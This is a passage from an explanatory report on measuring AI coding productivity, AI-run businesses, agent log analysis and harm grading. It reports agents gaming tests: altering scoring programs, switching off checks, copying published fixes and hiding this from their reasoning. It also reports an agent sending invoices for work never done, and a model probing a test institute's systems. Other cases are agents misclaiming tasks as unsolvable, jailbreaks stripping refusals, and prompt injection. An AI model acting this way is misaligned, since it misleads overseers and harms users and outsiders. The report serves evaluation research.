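Task times had become hard to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, so the times didn't always refer to equivalent work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

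METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers then couldn't keep individual tasks out of the comparison, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. But people choose for themselves when to use it, so other differences between them can look like effects of AI (confounding).

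He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

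He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's output in earlier months, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing AI users with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect of AI, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers. If adopters' output rises by 50% while their coworkers' rises by 10%, the estimated effect of adoption is a factor of 1.5/1.1 = 1.36. Their main estimate from the real data was 1.46.

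The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, in early 2026. It may have come from better models and automated code review, or from something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate AI's effect at between about 1.5 and 2.09 times and say that their data can't narrow the range. Even the lower estimate depends on the assumption that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their coworkers. Heavy users gained the most, but that may be because productive people use AI more.

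Developers who know the target can reach it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they don't seem to have done that here. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show that the additional code was worth having.

The share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise. For individual developers, the number of reverts grew 1.4 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, so reverts increased but made up a smaller share of their changes. Over the same period, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting a change, so a steady revert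 rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but poor evidence about faults that take a year to surface.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, until the software reached its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it didn't find gains from just any new tool.

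Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but their releases (packaged versions that people can install) rose by only 30%. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their model combines AI's output with human effort and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, such a model says

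output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*E*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the code coming in and *E* is the human effort available to deal with it. If *A* rises from 1 to 2.8 while *E* stays at 1, output grows by 24%. If *A* grew without limit, output would still grow by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

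The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different points in the same process. METR timed single tasks. A developer who supervises three agents at once may finish none of the three tasks sooner and still finish more tasks in a week, which He and colleagues would count as a gain. The age of the code matters too. METR's first trial took place largely in mature projects, and He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, a gain that was not statistically significant. The company in their study used automated review to keep changes moving. Where people still have to review and release the software, the extra code has to wait for them, which fits the much smaller rise in releases.

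Releases are also an imperfect endpoint, since one may contain a single correction and another a year's work. If developers now put more into each release, the gain is larger than 30%. Treating code as the final product is the opposite mistake. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

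### Agents that run a business

Income seems to avoid these problems, because customers pay only for what they want. Several trials have therefore given an agent a real business to run. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

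In a second phase, weeks with a loss became rare. By then, Anthropic had switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions, given the agent better tools for research and stock control, and opened more locations. The customers had also grown tired of haggling. With so many changes at once, we can't tell from the profit figures how much of the improvement came from the models. People also helped the agent run the business by delivering the goods, stacking the shelves and rescuing it from bad deals.

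The shop also shows why approval is a poor measure of benefit. Customers liked the discounts the agent gave them, but the owner paid for them. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. Customers would probably have rated both agents highly for decisions that lost the shop money.

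Customers can also approve of things that don't benefit them. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, and both agents were enthusiastic until a colleague mentioned that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. A refund agent could earn excellent ratings by promising every customer a refund by the next day. The shop would learn more by asking customers again a week later, when they know whether the money arrived.

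Results from other businesses depend on when they are measured. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under an AI manager in mid-April 2026. By May 12 it had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000, including setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Three days later, PYMNTS ran a much more positive headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the AI model often cost at least as much as the café took in, reports Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

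Andon Labs also has an AI-run shop in San Francisco. It started with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A human clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", so the shop's results partly reflect his work.

The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules included easy refunds and a ban on unsolicited sales messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

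| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it, much as an agent that returned empty responses could pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks. Claude's businesses found eleven buyers, and half of their combined loss came from one that sold funeral programmes. With five businesses per model and barely three days of trading, profit is weak evidence of which agent is the better manager. A comparison with people given the same money and time would help, since most of them might lose money too.

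When agents are judged by income, harmful work can even count as success. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but if the recipients had paid, that agent would have had the highest income by a wide margin.

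### A trial at the shop

The shop can avoid many of these problems because it handles a large number of similar requests. A program could randomly assign each new request either to an employee working alone or to one who starts from the agent's draft. Employees then couldn't save the agent for easy cases. The shop's software would record all the time they spend on a request over the following 30 days, including time spent on any complaint, so nobody would have to estimate it from memory.

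Measuring time alone isn't enough, because employees could save it by sending worse letters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies that want to track how far AI has taken over their research combine measures with different weaknesses. Following the same advice, the shop should also count the customers who write again and have people grade a random sample of letters from both groups without knowing which group each letter came from. The trial should run for months instead of days, because employees may get faster as they learn what the agent does badly, or they may come to trust it and stop reading its drafts closely.

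Smaller savings take more requests to detect. If handling times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, about 250 requests in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 2 minutes at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 0.2-minute saving that remained after counting missed errors would take about 25,000 requests in each group. A shop can safely ignore a saving that hard to detect.

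## Reading the record of the run

The shop's trial can show whether the agent's drafts save time, but someone has to read the logs to find out why some drafts are wrong. Log analysis is the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did and what it handed over. Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmark scores aren't credible without it, because an agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because of a fault in the test.

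### What a log must contain

Any part missing from a log limits the questions an evaluator can answer.

| Part of the log | What nobody can judge without it |
|---|---|
| All instructions and rules the agent received | Whether an unusual step was cheating |
| The tools it had | Whether it could have done the task at all |
| Tool calls, their results and error messages | Whether it made a false claim or a tool misled it |
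| Its written reasoning, if any | What it was trying to do |
| The reason the run ended | Whether it gave up or ran out of time |
| The deliverable, and the grader's rubric and verdict | Whether the fault lies in the work or in the grading |

An agent's instructions can be hard to recover because the benchmark, the software around the agent and the model's developer may each supply some. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between two of these sources in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the surrounding software's were to return an answer anyway and mark it in a separate field. Some agents then put their explanation for not answering where the answer belonged and lost points, which someone who saw only the benchmark's instructions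 would have blamed on the agents.

Error messages matter because the agent reads them too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark of harmful requests whose error messages revealed to agents that they were in a test, by showing a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an intention may appear there first. But reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute examined security tests in which agents had tried to cheat. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, the models described what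 they had done as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator therefore needs the record of the actions as well as the agent's account of them.

### From a broad question to a count

Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing a question first, because the question determines how much evidence the evaluator needs. One log of a coding agent deleting a customer's database is enough to prove that this can happen. But to claim that agents succeed more often when they test their own code, an evaluator needs accurate labels on many runs, including runs in which the agent tested nothing.

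The evaluator then checks that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. For example, the evaluator needs every rule the agent was given to decide whether it cheated, and the score of every run to link a habit to success.

The evaluator next reads examples with a broad question in mind, such as "was this run graded fairly?", notes what makes cases hard to classify, and turns the question into a rubric. Kirgis and colleagues did this for airline tasks and ended up with a short series of tests. They count a failed run as the benchmark's fault only if the agent obeyed the written policy, reasonably followed the customer's wishes, and failed because either the stored answer conflicted with the policy or the database, or the request had more than one sensible reading.

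A model can apply the finished rubric to the remaining logs. People then label a sample of logs that nobody used to write the rubric, and the evaluator measures the model's errors against their labels, as with any other grader.

The last step relates the labels to the scores. If agents cheat only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating hasn't inflated the score. To see whether a behaviour goes with success, the evaluator can calculate a risk ratio:

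risk ratio = success rate with the behaviour / success rate without it.

Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Telling every agent to verify its work might not raise success rates as much, because an agent that is stuck has nothing to verify. Kirgis and colleagues advise adjusting for differences between tasks and models and avoiding causal claims without an experiment.

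Dubois and colleagues give a more practical version in seven steps. They add a searchable database, from which the evaluator removes incomplete runs and private data, and more advice on which logs to read by hand. An agent that succeeds in very few steps may have taken a shortcut, a run that hit its step limit may indicate a broken tool, and an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones may have met a fault in the test. The last step also covers uses that need no statistics, such as an automatic alert when a deployed agent does something forbidden.

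Dubois and colleagues' worked example uses capture-the-flag puzzles, security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string. Scores were lower than expected, and in some logs the agents had declined to take key steps, calling them too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals because the agents phrased them differently. The researchers then had a model sort each log into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal without any attempt. At first the model sometimes went on solving the puzzle instead of sorting the log, so they rewrote the prompt.

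The model's categories matched the labels on 99.0% of 400 logs, but one researcher had supplied those labels. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents quit by claiming a puzzle was unsolvable. The team then widened the definition of indirect refusal and compared the model with the same labelled logs again. A fresh set of logs would have tested the new definition more fairly.

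Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, a free program that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. The program stores and searches logs, and compares the results with people's labels. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a similar tool from the research organisation Transluce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, contributed to the seven-step guide. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI says its advice came from tools it had built to find cheating in its own tests.

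### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues tried their procedure on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The score they examined is the share of tasks that an agent would pass on all of five attempts. If the agent passed *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5),

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of *n*. An agent that passed nine attempts out of ten gets 126/252 = 0.5, because half of the possible sets of five include the failed attempt. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if the agent passed them all and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all tasks.

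This measure distinguishes between agents that have the same ordinary pass rate. An agent that always passes half the tasks and never passes the others scores 50% on both measures. An agent that has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt also has a 50% pass rate, but its five-attempt score is about 3% (0.5⁵). The measure also magnifies occasional faults in the test. If the simulated customer makes the run fail by going off script in one conversation out of five, a perfect agent will pass all five attempts only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

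Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker models did. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the logs with the policy and the stored answers, and checked every task themselves. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stored answer conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The agent must cancel a booking that the policy doesn't let it cancel |
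| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a booking, but the instructions don't specify which one |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a seat changes only the price |

The models' average five-attempt score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Those scores are equivalent to 10.4 and 10 tasks, so the models had almost never passed a faulty task on all five attempts. The score nearly doubled because discarding the faulty tasks halved the number of tasks but hardly changed the number of successes.

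The corrected score may still be too high or too low, because the rubric applies only to runs that failed. It can identify good work that failed but not bad work that passed. Zhu and colleagues used an empty-response agent to show that bad work can pass some airline tasks. Checking the passing runs just as thoroughly might also have removed some of the successes.

The number 25 also depends on who is judging. Researchers at Amazon had examined the same tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The number of tasks to discard is therefore 20 if both teams must have flagged a task, or 29 if one team is enough. Because the teams worked independently, their agreement on 20 tasks is good evidence that a large part of the benchmark was faulty.

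Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether the scores show that an agent is ready for real customers, who will try to persuade it to break the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A model searched these logs for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar five-attempt scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

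An improper refund changes the database, so the state check would normally fail such a run. But it would also fail an agent that refused the refund and then made a mistake with a booking. An airline would much prefer the second agent, because customers soon learn which companies give in. The comparison rests on only 13 tasks, and both models are old. The rubric also attributes a violation to persuasion when it follows pressure from the customer and gives them what they asked for. Running the same requests with a customer who accepts the first refusal would show how often the agent breaks the rule without pressure.

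### Passing without doing the task

Researchers reading logs have also found agents that passed without doing what the test was meant to measure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that altered the tests or the scoring program, or found an answer that the scoring program had stored. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, perhaps because the agent could read the whole scoring program.

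CAISI used models to search its old logs for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Some agents had looked up published solutions or read a later version of the software that already contained the fix. Others had passed the grading without solving the problem, for example by switching off the check that revealed a bug. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. On one set of security puzzles, every model tried to guess the answer at least once, but no guess was correct.

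Kapoor and colleagues found eight runs in which agents got a benchmark's answers from the internet. They also found that a ready-made agent distributed with τ-bench had real test questions among its worked examples. The agent had done nothing wrong, but the leak made its scores worthless, and the researchers discovered it only after paying for the runs.

Evaluators who find such runs must still decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as failures, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had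 no data.

Each treatment measures something different. Counting a run as a failure because the agent cheated can understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but is a fair way to score whether it did the job. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and anyone who publishes only one should explain how they treated the cheating.

### Faults that hide ability

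Faults in the test can also make an agent look worse than it is. On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. This alone doesn't prove that the obstacles caused the failures, since agents may also meet them and recover in successful runs.

Repairing the fault and running the test again gives stronger evidence. Kirgis and colleagues report that Transluce raised performance on a security test by 10% when it installed missing software packages. They also cite a scoring bug that caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on METR's tasks to be underestimated by 16%. They give another example from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, where overly strict numerical limits caused Claude Opus 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 17%.

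On AssistantBench, where the instructions are not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the evidence was sufficient. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs and reports both refusals and faulty tools. In a test of dangerous abilities, mistaking a refusal for inability is a serious error, because a different prompt might get the model to cooperate.

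### Could better tests replace log analysis?

Many of these problems are faults in the tests, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests can't prevent them all because evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable.

Their own airline study supports this reply only in part. The stored answers that broke the airline's policy were wrong before any agent ran, and a reviewer could have found them by comparing each answer with the policy. Two reviewers did that kind of check for τ-Knowledge. The reply is much stronger for shortcuts, because METR had tried out its tasks on people and agents to make them hard to cheat, and newer models still found ways to cheat.

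Clearer rules don't reliably prevent cheating. When METR added instructions to one task telling o3 not to cheat or to solve it in the intended way, the model still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts with each instruction. Closing a loophole works better but can also block legitimate methods. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access but allows approved websites in its security tests, because agents had good reasons to look things up during those tests.

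CAISI learned which loopholes to close by reading logs. Zhu and colleagues similarly advise developers, in their checklist for better tests, to inspect surprising results from trial runs. In practice, then, improving tests is hard to separate from analyzing logs. Careful design can greatly reduce the number of faults that turn up later, but evaluators still have to check the logs when a new model arrives.

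### If the result is right, does the route matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test environment won't be repeated outside it. They are answering the objection that users care about results, and that finding an unexpected solution arguably shows skill.

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) give the example of some robot-walking programs that score about the same on standard tests. When researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the programs that relied on sensors got much worse, while a simple program that used none kept working. Cherep and colleagues also imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by listening and the other by making threats. The client gets the same contract either way, but the threats may make it harder to deal with that supplier again.

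The objection is right about shortcuts that are also available and acceptable in real work. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent finds a good published fix, using it may be the best thing to do. CAISI objects to this in its tests because the tests present old problems as if they were new, and a programmer facing a new bug would have no published fix to copy. So an evaluator has to ask whether the shortcut would exist in real work and whether the user would allow it. A log can show that the agent took the shortcut, but the best way to find out whether the agent can manage without it is to block it and run the task again.

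### Who checks the log readers?

Evaluators usually need a model to read long logs, and that model makes mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. They also consider a close reading of a few logs more valuable than the extra runs the same money would buy, though they give no figures.

In their airline study, human checkers judged 25 tasks faulty. Among the model readers, GPT-5 caught 23 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 sound tasks and Claude flagged nine. An evaluator who trusted GPT-5 would have thrown out 35 tasks instead of 25. The human checkers had started from the models' suggestions, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

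Model readers are therefore useful for deciding which logs people should read, but their raw counts can be badly wrong. CAISI deliberately starts with readers that flag too much, then has people remove the false alarms. It also combines the verdicts of several models, and its readers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution. If a reader also quotes its evidence, as the shop's letter grader does, a person can settle each alarm, which avoids an endless chain of graders checking other graders.

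Missed cases are a harder problem because there is no flagged passage to check. To find cheating in runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared inspecting unusually high scores with having a model read the logs. Both methods found the same two cases, the model found two more, and inspecting high scores found one that the model had missed. If the methods miss cases independently, the likely total is about six (4 × 3 / 2), one more than the five they found together. But both probably overlook well-hidden cheating, so the true number could be higher.

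UK AISI treats its counts as minimums for this reason. Reading a random sample of unflagged logs gives some idea of what the model misses, if the readers can recognise cheating. METR warns that recognising it already takes close knowledge of the task in some cases, and may become harder as models improve.

### The refund agent's logs

The evaluator returns to the 200 runs of the agent's old version, because people have already graded its letters. After reading 30 logs, the evaluator writes a rubric with three questions and has a model apply it to the rest. Staff then check the model's labels on 40 logs that nobody used to write the rubric.

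In ten of the 40 runs that failed the database comparison, a fault in the test software made the payment tool return an error every time, so no agent could have issued the refund. Excluding those ten runs raises the success rate from 60% to 63% (120 out of 190).

The shop also wants to know why so many letters explained the refund wrongly. In 100 of the 160 runs with a correct refund, the agent reopened the refund record before writing, and 90 of those letters were acceptable. In the other 60 it didn't reopen the record, and only 30 letters were acceptable. Letters were therefore 1.8 times as likely to be acceptable when the agent reopened the record (a risk ratio of 0.90/0.50). But the agent may have skipped the record mainly on complicated requests, which could also explain the difference. So the shop tells it to reopen the record on a random half of new requests and compares the letters.

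The shop's rules require the agent to look at the customer's photo before refunding, but in 45 of the 160 runs it never opened the photo. This made no difference to the score, because every customer in the test had received a damaged item. In those runs, the agent would probably also have refunded a customer whose photo showed an undamaged lamp. The evaluator adds requests with such photos to the test, and for these the correct final state of the database contains no refund.

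## Assessing harm

A single count of "harmful runs" would treat harms of different severity as equal. An agent that refunds an undamaged lamp costs the shop the price of the lamp, while one that puts a stranger's address in a letter may endanger a person who never used the agent. An evaluator also has to look for these two kinds of harm in different places.

### Four ways agents do harm

| Case | Example | Evidence the evaluator needs | Why the final state may not show it |
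|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out a harmful request | It invoices people for work nobody did | The request, and how far the agent got | The agent did what the user asked, so the check passes |
| It carries out an ordinary request with harmful side effects | It shares one file by making the whole folder public | Everything the agent read, changed or sent | The check inspects only the file |
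| It hands over a harmful deliverable | A letter contains another customer's address | The deliverable, and records to compare it with | The check confirms that a letter exists, not what it reveals |
| Hostile content misleads it | Text hidden in a web form tells it to send data elsewhere | The hostile text, and what the agent did after reading it | The agent may finish the user's task as well as the attacker's |

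The same harmful action can have different causes. If an agent emails a shop's customer list to an outside address, a dishonest employee may have asked for it, the agent may have attached the wrong file to an ordinary message, or it may have followed instructions hidden in a customer's complaint (an attack called prompt injection). Copying the list doesn't alter it, so in all three cases the shop's database looks the same as after a harmless run. The evaluator needs the log to tell the causes apart, which matters because each has a different fix.

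A failed state check can hide harm too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent gets the same score for making a small syntax error as for deleting an entire branch of a project. They also mention agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Sometimes an agent attempts something dangerous but does no damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a configuration error made one of its security tests impossible to solve, and that the model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt did no damage, so an evaluator who counted only damage would have recorded it as a harmless failure.

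### Grading severity

To grade a harmful act, an evaluator has to establish whom it affected, how badly, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the agent had the authority to do it.

Whether an agent had the authority to act is a separate question from whether it did damage. In 45 runs, the refund agent broke the shop's rules by not opening the customer's photo, but nobody lost anything. An agent may also delete a customer's records with full permission and still cause serious harm. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents in business software, ranks the organisation's rules above the user's preferences, and the user's preferences above the instructions for the task. If company policy is to keep new code private, the agent should do so even when a user asks it to publish the code.

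Evaluators also have to decide whether to grade the damage that occurred or the risk the agent took. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) grades risk. It counts an action as unsafe if it would do significant damage that the task doesn't call for, or help cause such damage. Examples include exposing data, weakening security and acting on the wrong target. By this standard, making a private folder public is unsafe even if no stranger ever opens it. That is sensible for a test, because whether a stranger looks is mostly luck.

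The shop's staff now grade harm in all 200 runs of the agent's old version. Nobody had read the letters from the 40 runs that failed the database comparison, because the evaluator had excluded those runs before people graded the letters. In those 40 runs, the staff find one more disclosure of another customer's details and nine more wrong explanations. They count each run once, under its worst fault.

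| What the agent did | Runs | Whom it affected | Can the shop undo it? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed another customer's details | 5 | Someone unconnected with the request | No | Serious |
| Cancelled a second order | 2 | The customer | Usually, if someone notices in time | Moderate |
| Refunded the order twice | 3 | The shop | Usually | Minor |
| Explained the refund wrongly | 45 | The customer | Yes, with another letter | Minor |

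The agent's rate of harm is 27.5% if every row counts, 3.5% if only moderate and serious harm counts, and 2.5% if only serious harm counts. The shop should publish the count at each level, because an average severity would make a few disclosures hard to see among many harmless runs. The shop made disclosure a critical criterion in its rubric for the same reason.

### Reporting completion and harm together

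A completion rate alone hides damage, while a harm rate alone rewards an agent that does nothing. Levy and colleagues combine them in a measure called Completion under Policy (CuP). Let *C*ₜ be 1 if the agent completes task *t* and 0 otherwise, and let *V*ₜ be the number of policy violations in the run. For *T* tasks,

CuP = (1/*T*) Σ *C*ₜ · 1[*V*ₜ = 0],

where the bracketed term is 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any. An agent therefore earns credit only for tasks that it completes without breaking a single rule.

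The benchmark has 375 tasks with 3,057 policies attached. Programs check the log for violations, such as opening a forbidden page, entering an invented phone number or deleting a record without asking. The simulated user approves every request for permission, so an agent that asks first can still finish the task.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o. Their results are now dated, but they show what the measure adds. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% within policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. This scoring was lenient, because each agent had three attempts at a task and needed to succeed only once. When all three attempts had to succeed within policy, the scores fell to between 2% and 5%. The stricter rule is more informative about harm, because a compliant third attempt doesn't restore a record that the agent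 deleted in the first.

The least capable agent, WebVoyager, completed 12.8% of the tasks, and 10.3% without violating a policy. About 80% of its completed tasks were free of violations, compared with 58% for another agent that completed twice as many. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to WebVoyager seldom getting far enough in a task for the rules to apply, so this ratio can make a less capable agent look safer.

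CuP falls as the number of rules rises, from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to handle many constraints at once. But part of the decline would occur even if extra rules didn't confuse agents, because each rule, like each required rubric criterion, is another chance to fail. CuP scores from tests with different numbers of rules are therefore not comparable.

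The measure also gives zero to refusals, harmless failures and harmful failures alike. If only moderate and serious harm counts, the refund agent issued the correct refund harmlessly in 156 of 200 runs and harmfully in four. It failed harmlessly in 37 and harmfully in three. Its CuP is 156/200, or 78%, and would still be 78% if all 40 failures had been harmful. Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts.

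### Test designs and their graders

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents respond to harmful requests. It has 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and versions with more open-ended wording and added hints bring the total to 440. The agent works with imitation tools, such as an email program that sends nothing. In one task, a user asks for a forged passport. Ordinary code checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A model grader checks only whether the email requests a passport for the named person. The harm score is the share of these checks the agent satisfies, so a higher score is worse.

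An agent may get a low harm score because it refused or because it was incompetent. To distinguish the two, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each harmful task. For the passport task, the harmless version is to report a lost passport to a consulate. An agent that scores 10% on the harmful tasks and 90% on the harmless ones is capable but unwilling to do the harmful ones, while an agent that scores 10% and 15% can hardly do either kind of task.

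In the published results, which are from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a harm score of 13.5%. The score rose to 68.7% when the evaluators added a jailbreak, a text designed to stop a model from refusing, to each request. On the requests it then accepted, the agent scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless twins, so the jailbreak had removed most of the refusals without making the agent less competent. These figures are too old to describe current models, but the method of comparing twins still works.

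ToolEmu, from 2023, tests whether agents cause accidental harm when their users mean well. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it uses a language model to simulate the tools' responses and a model to grade safety violations. An evaluator can therefore test an agent with access to a bank account or a door lock without building either. However, the simulated responses may be inconsistent, and a model's mistakes can affect both the test and the grade. AgentHarm's fixed tools avoid this but support only the actions that the developers expected.

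OS-Harm (2025) tests agents on OSWorld's simulated desktop computers. Its tasks cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. A model grader judges whether the agent completed the task and whether it acted safely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan argue that many tasks in such tests make the harmful goal or the attack obvious, whereas a lot of damage in ordinary computer use comes from careless shortcuts.

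Their own benchmark therefore keeps OSWorld's harmless instructions but alters the computer. It adds extra files, protected settings or similar names so that a convenient shortcut would damage something, but always leaves a safe way to finish. The grader keeps OSWorld's original state check and adds checks for the damage. The original check would have passed the agent on all 45 tasks, but the agent finished 28 safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%).

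So state checks can detect harm when someone has worked out in advance what the agent might damage. Every task contained a trap, and the agent could already do the original version, so the 37.8% figure doesn't estimate how often agents cause damage in everyday use.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tried a guardrail, a model that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The best one matched people's labels on 79.9% of 324 separate actions. In full tasks, it cut unsafe completions from 17 to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28 and the other two tasks went unfinished. Accuracy on single actions was therefore a poor guide to how much the guardrail would improve a whole run.

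### OpenAI's test of unintended outcomes

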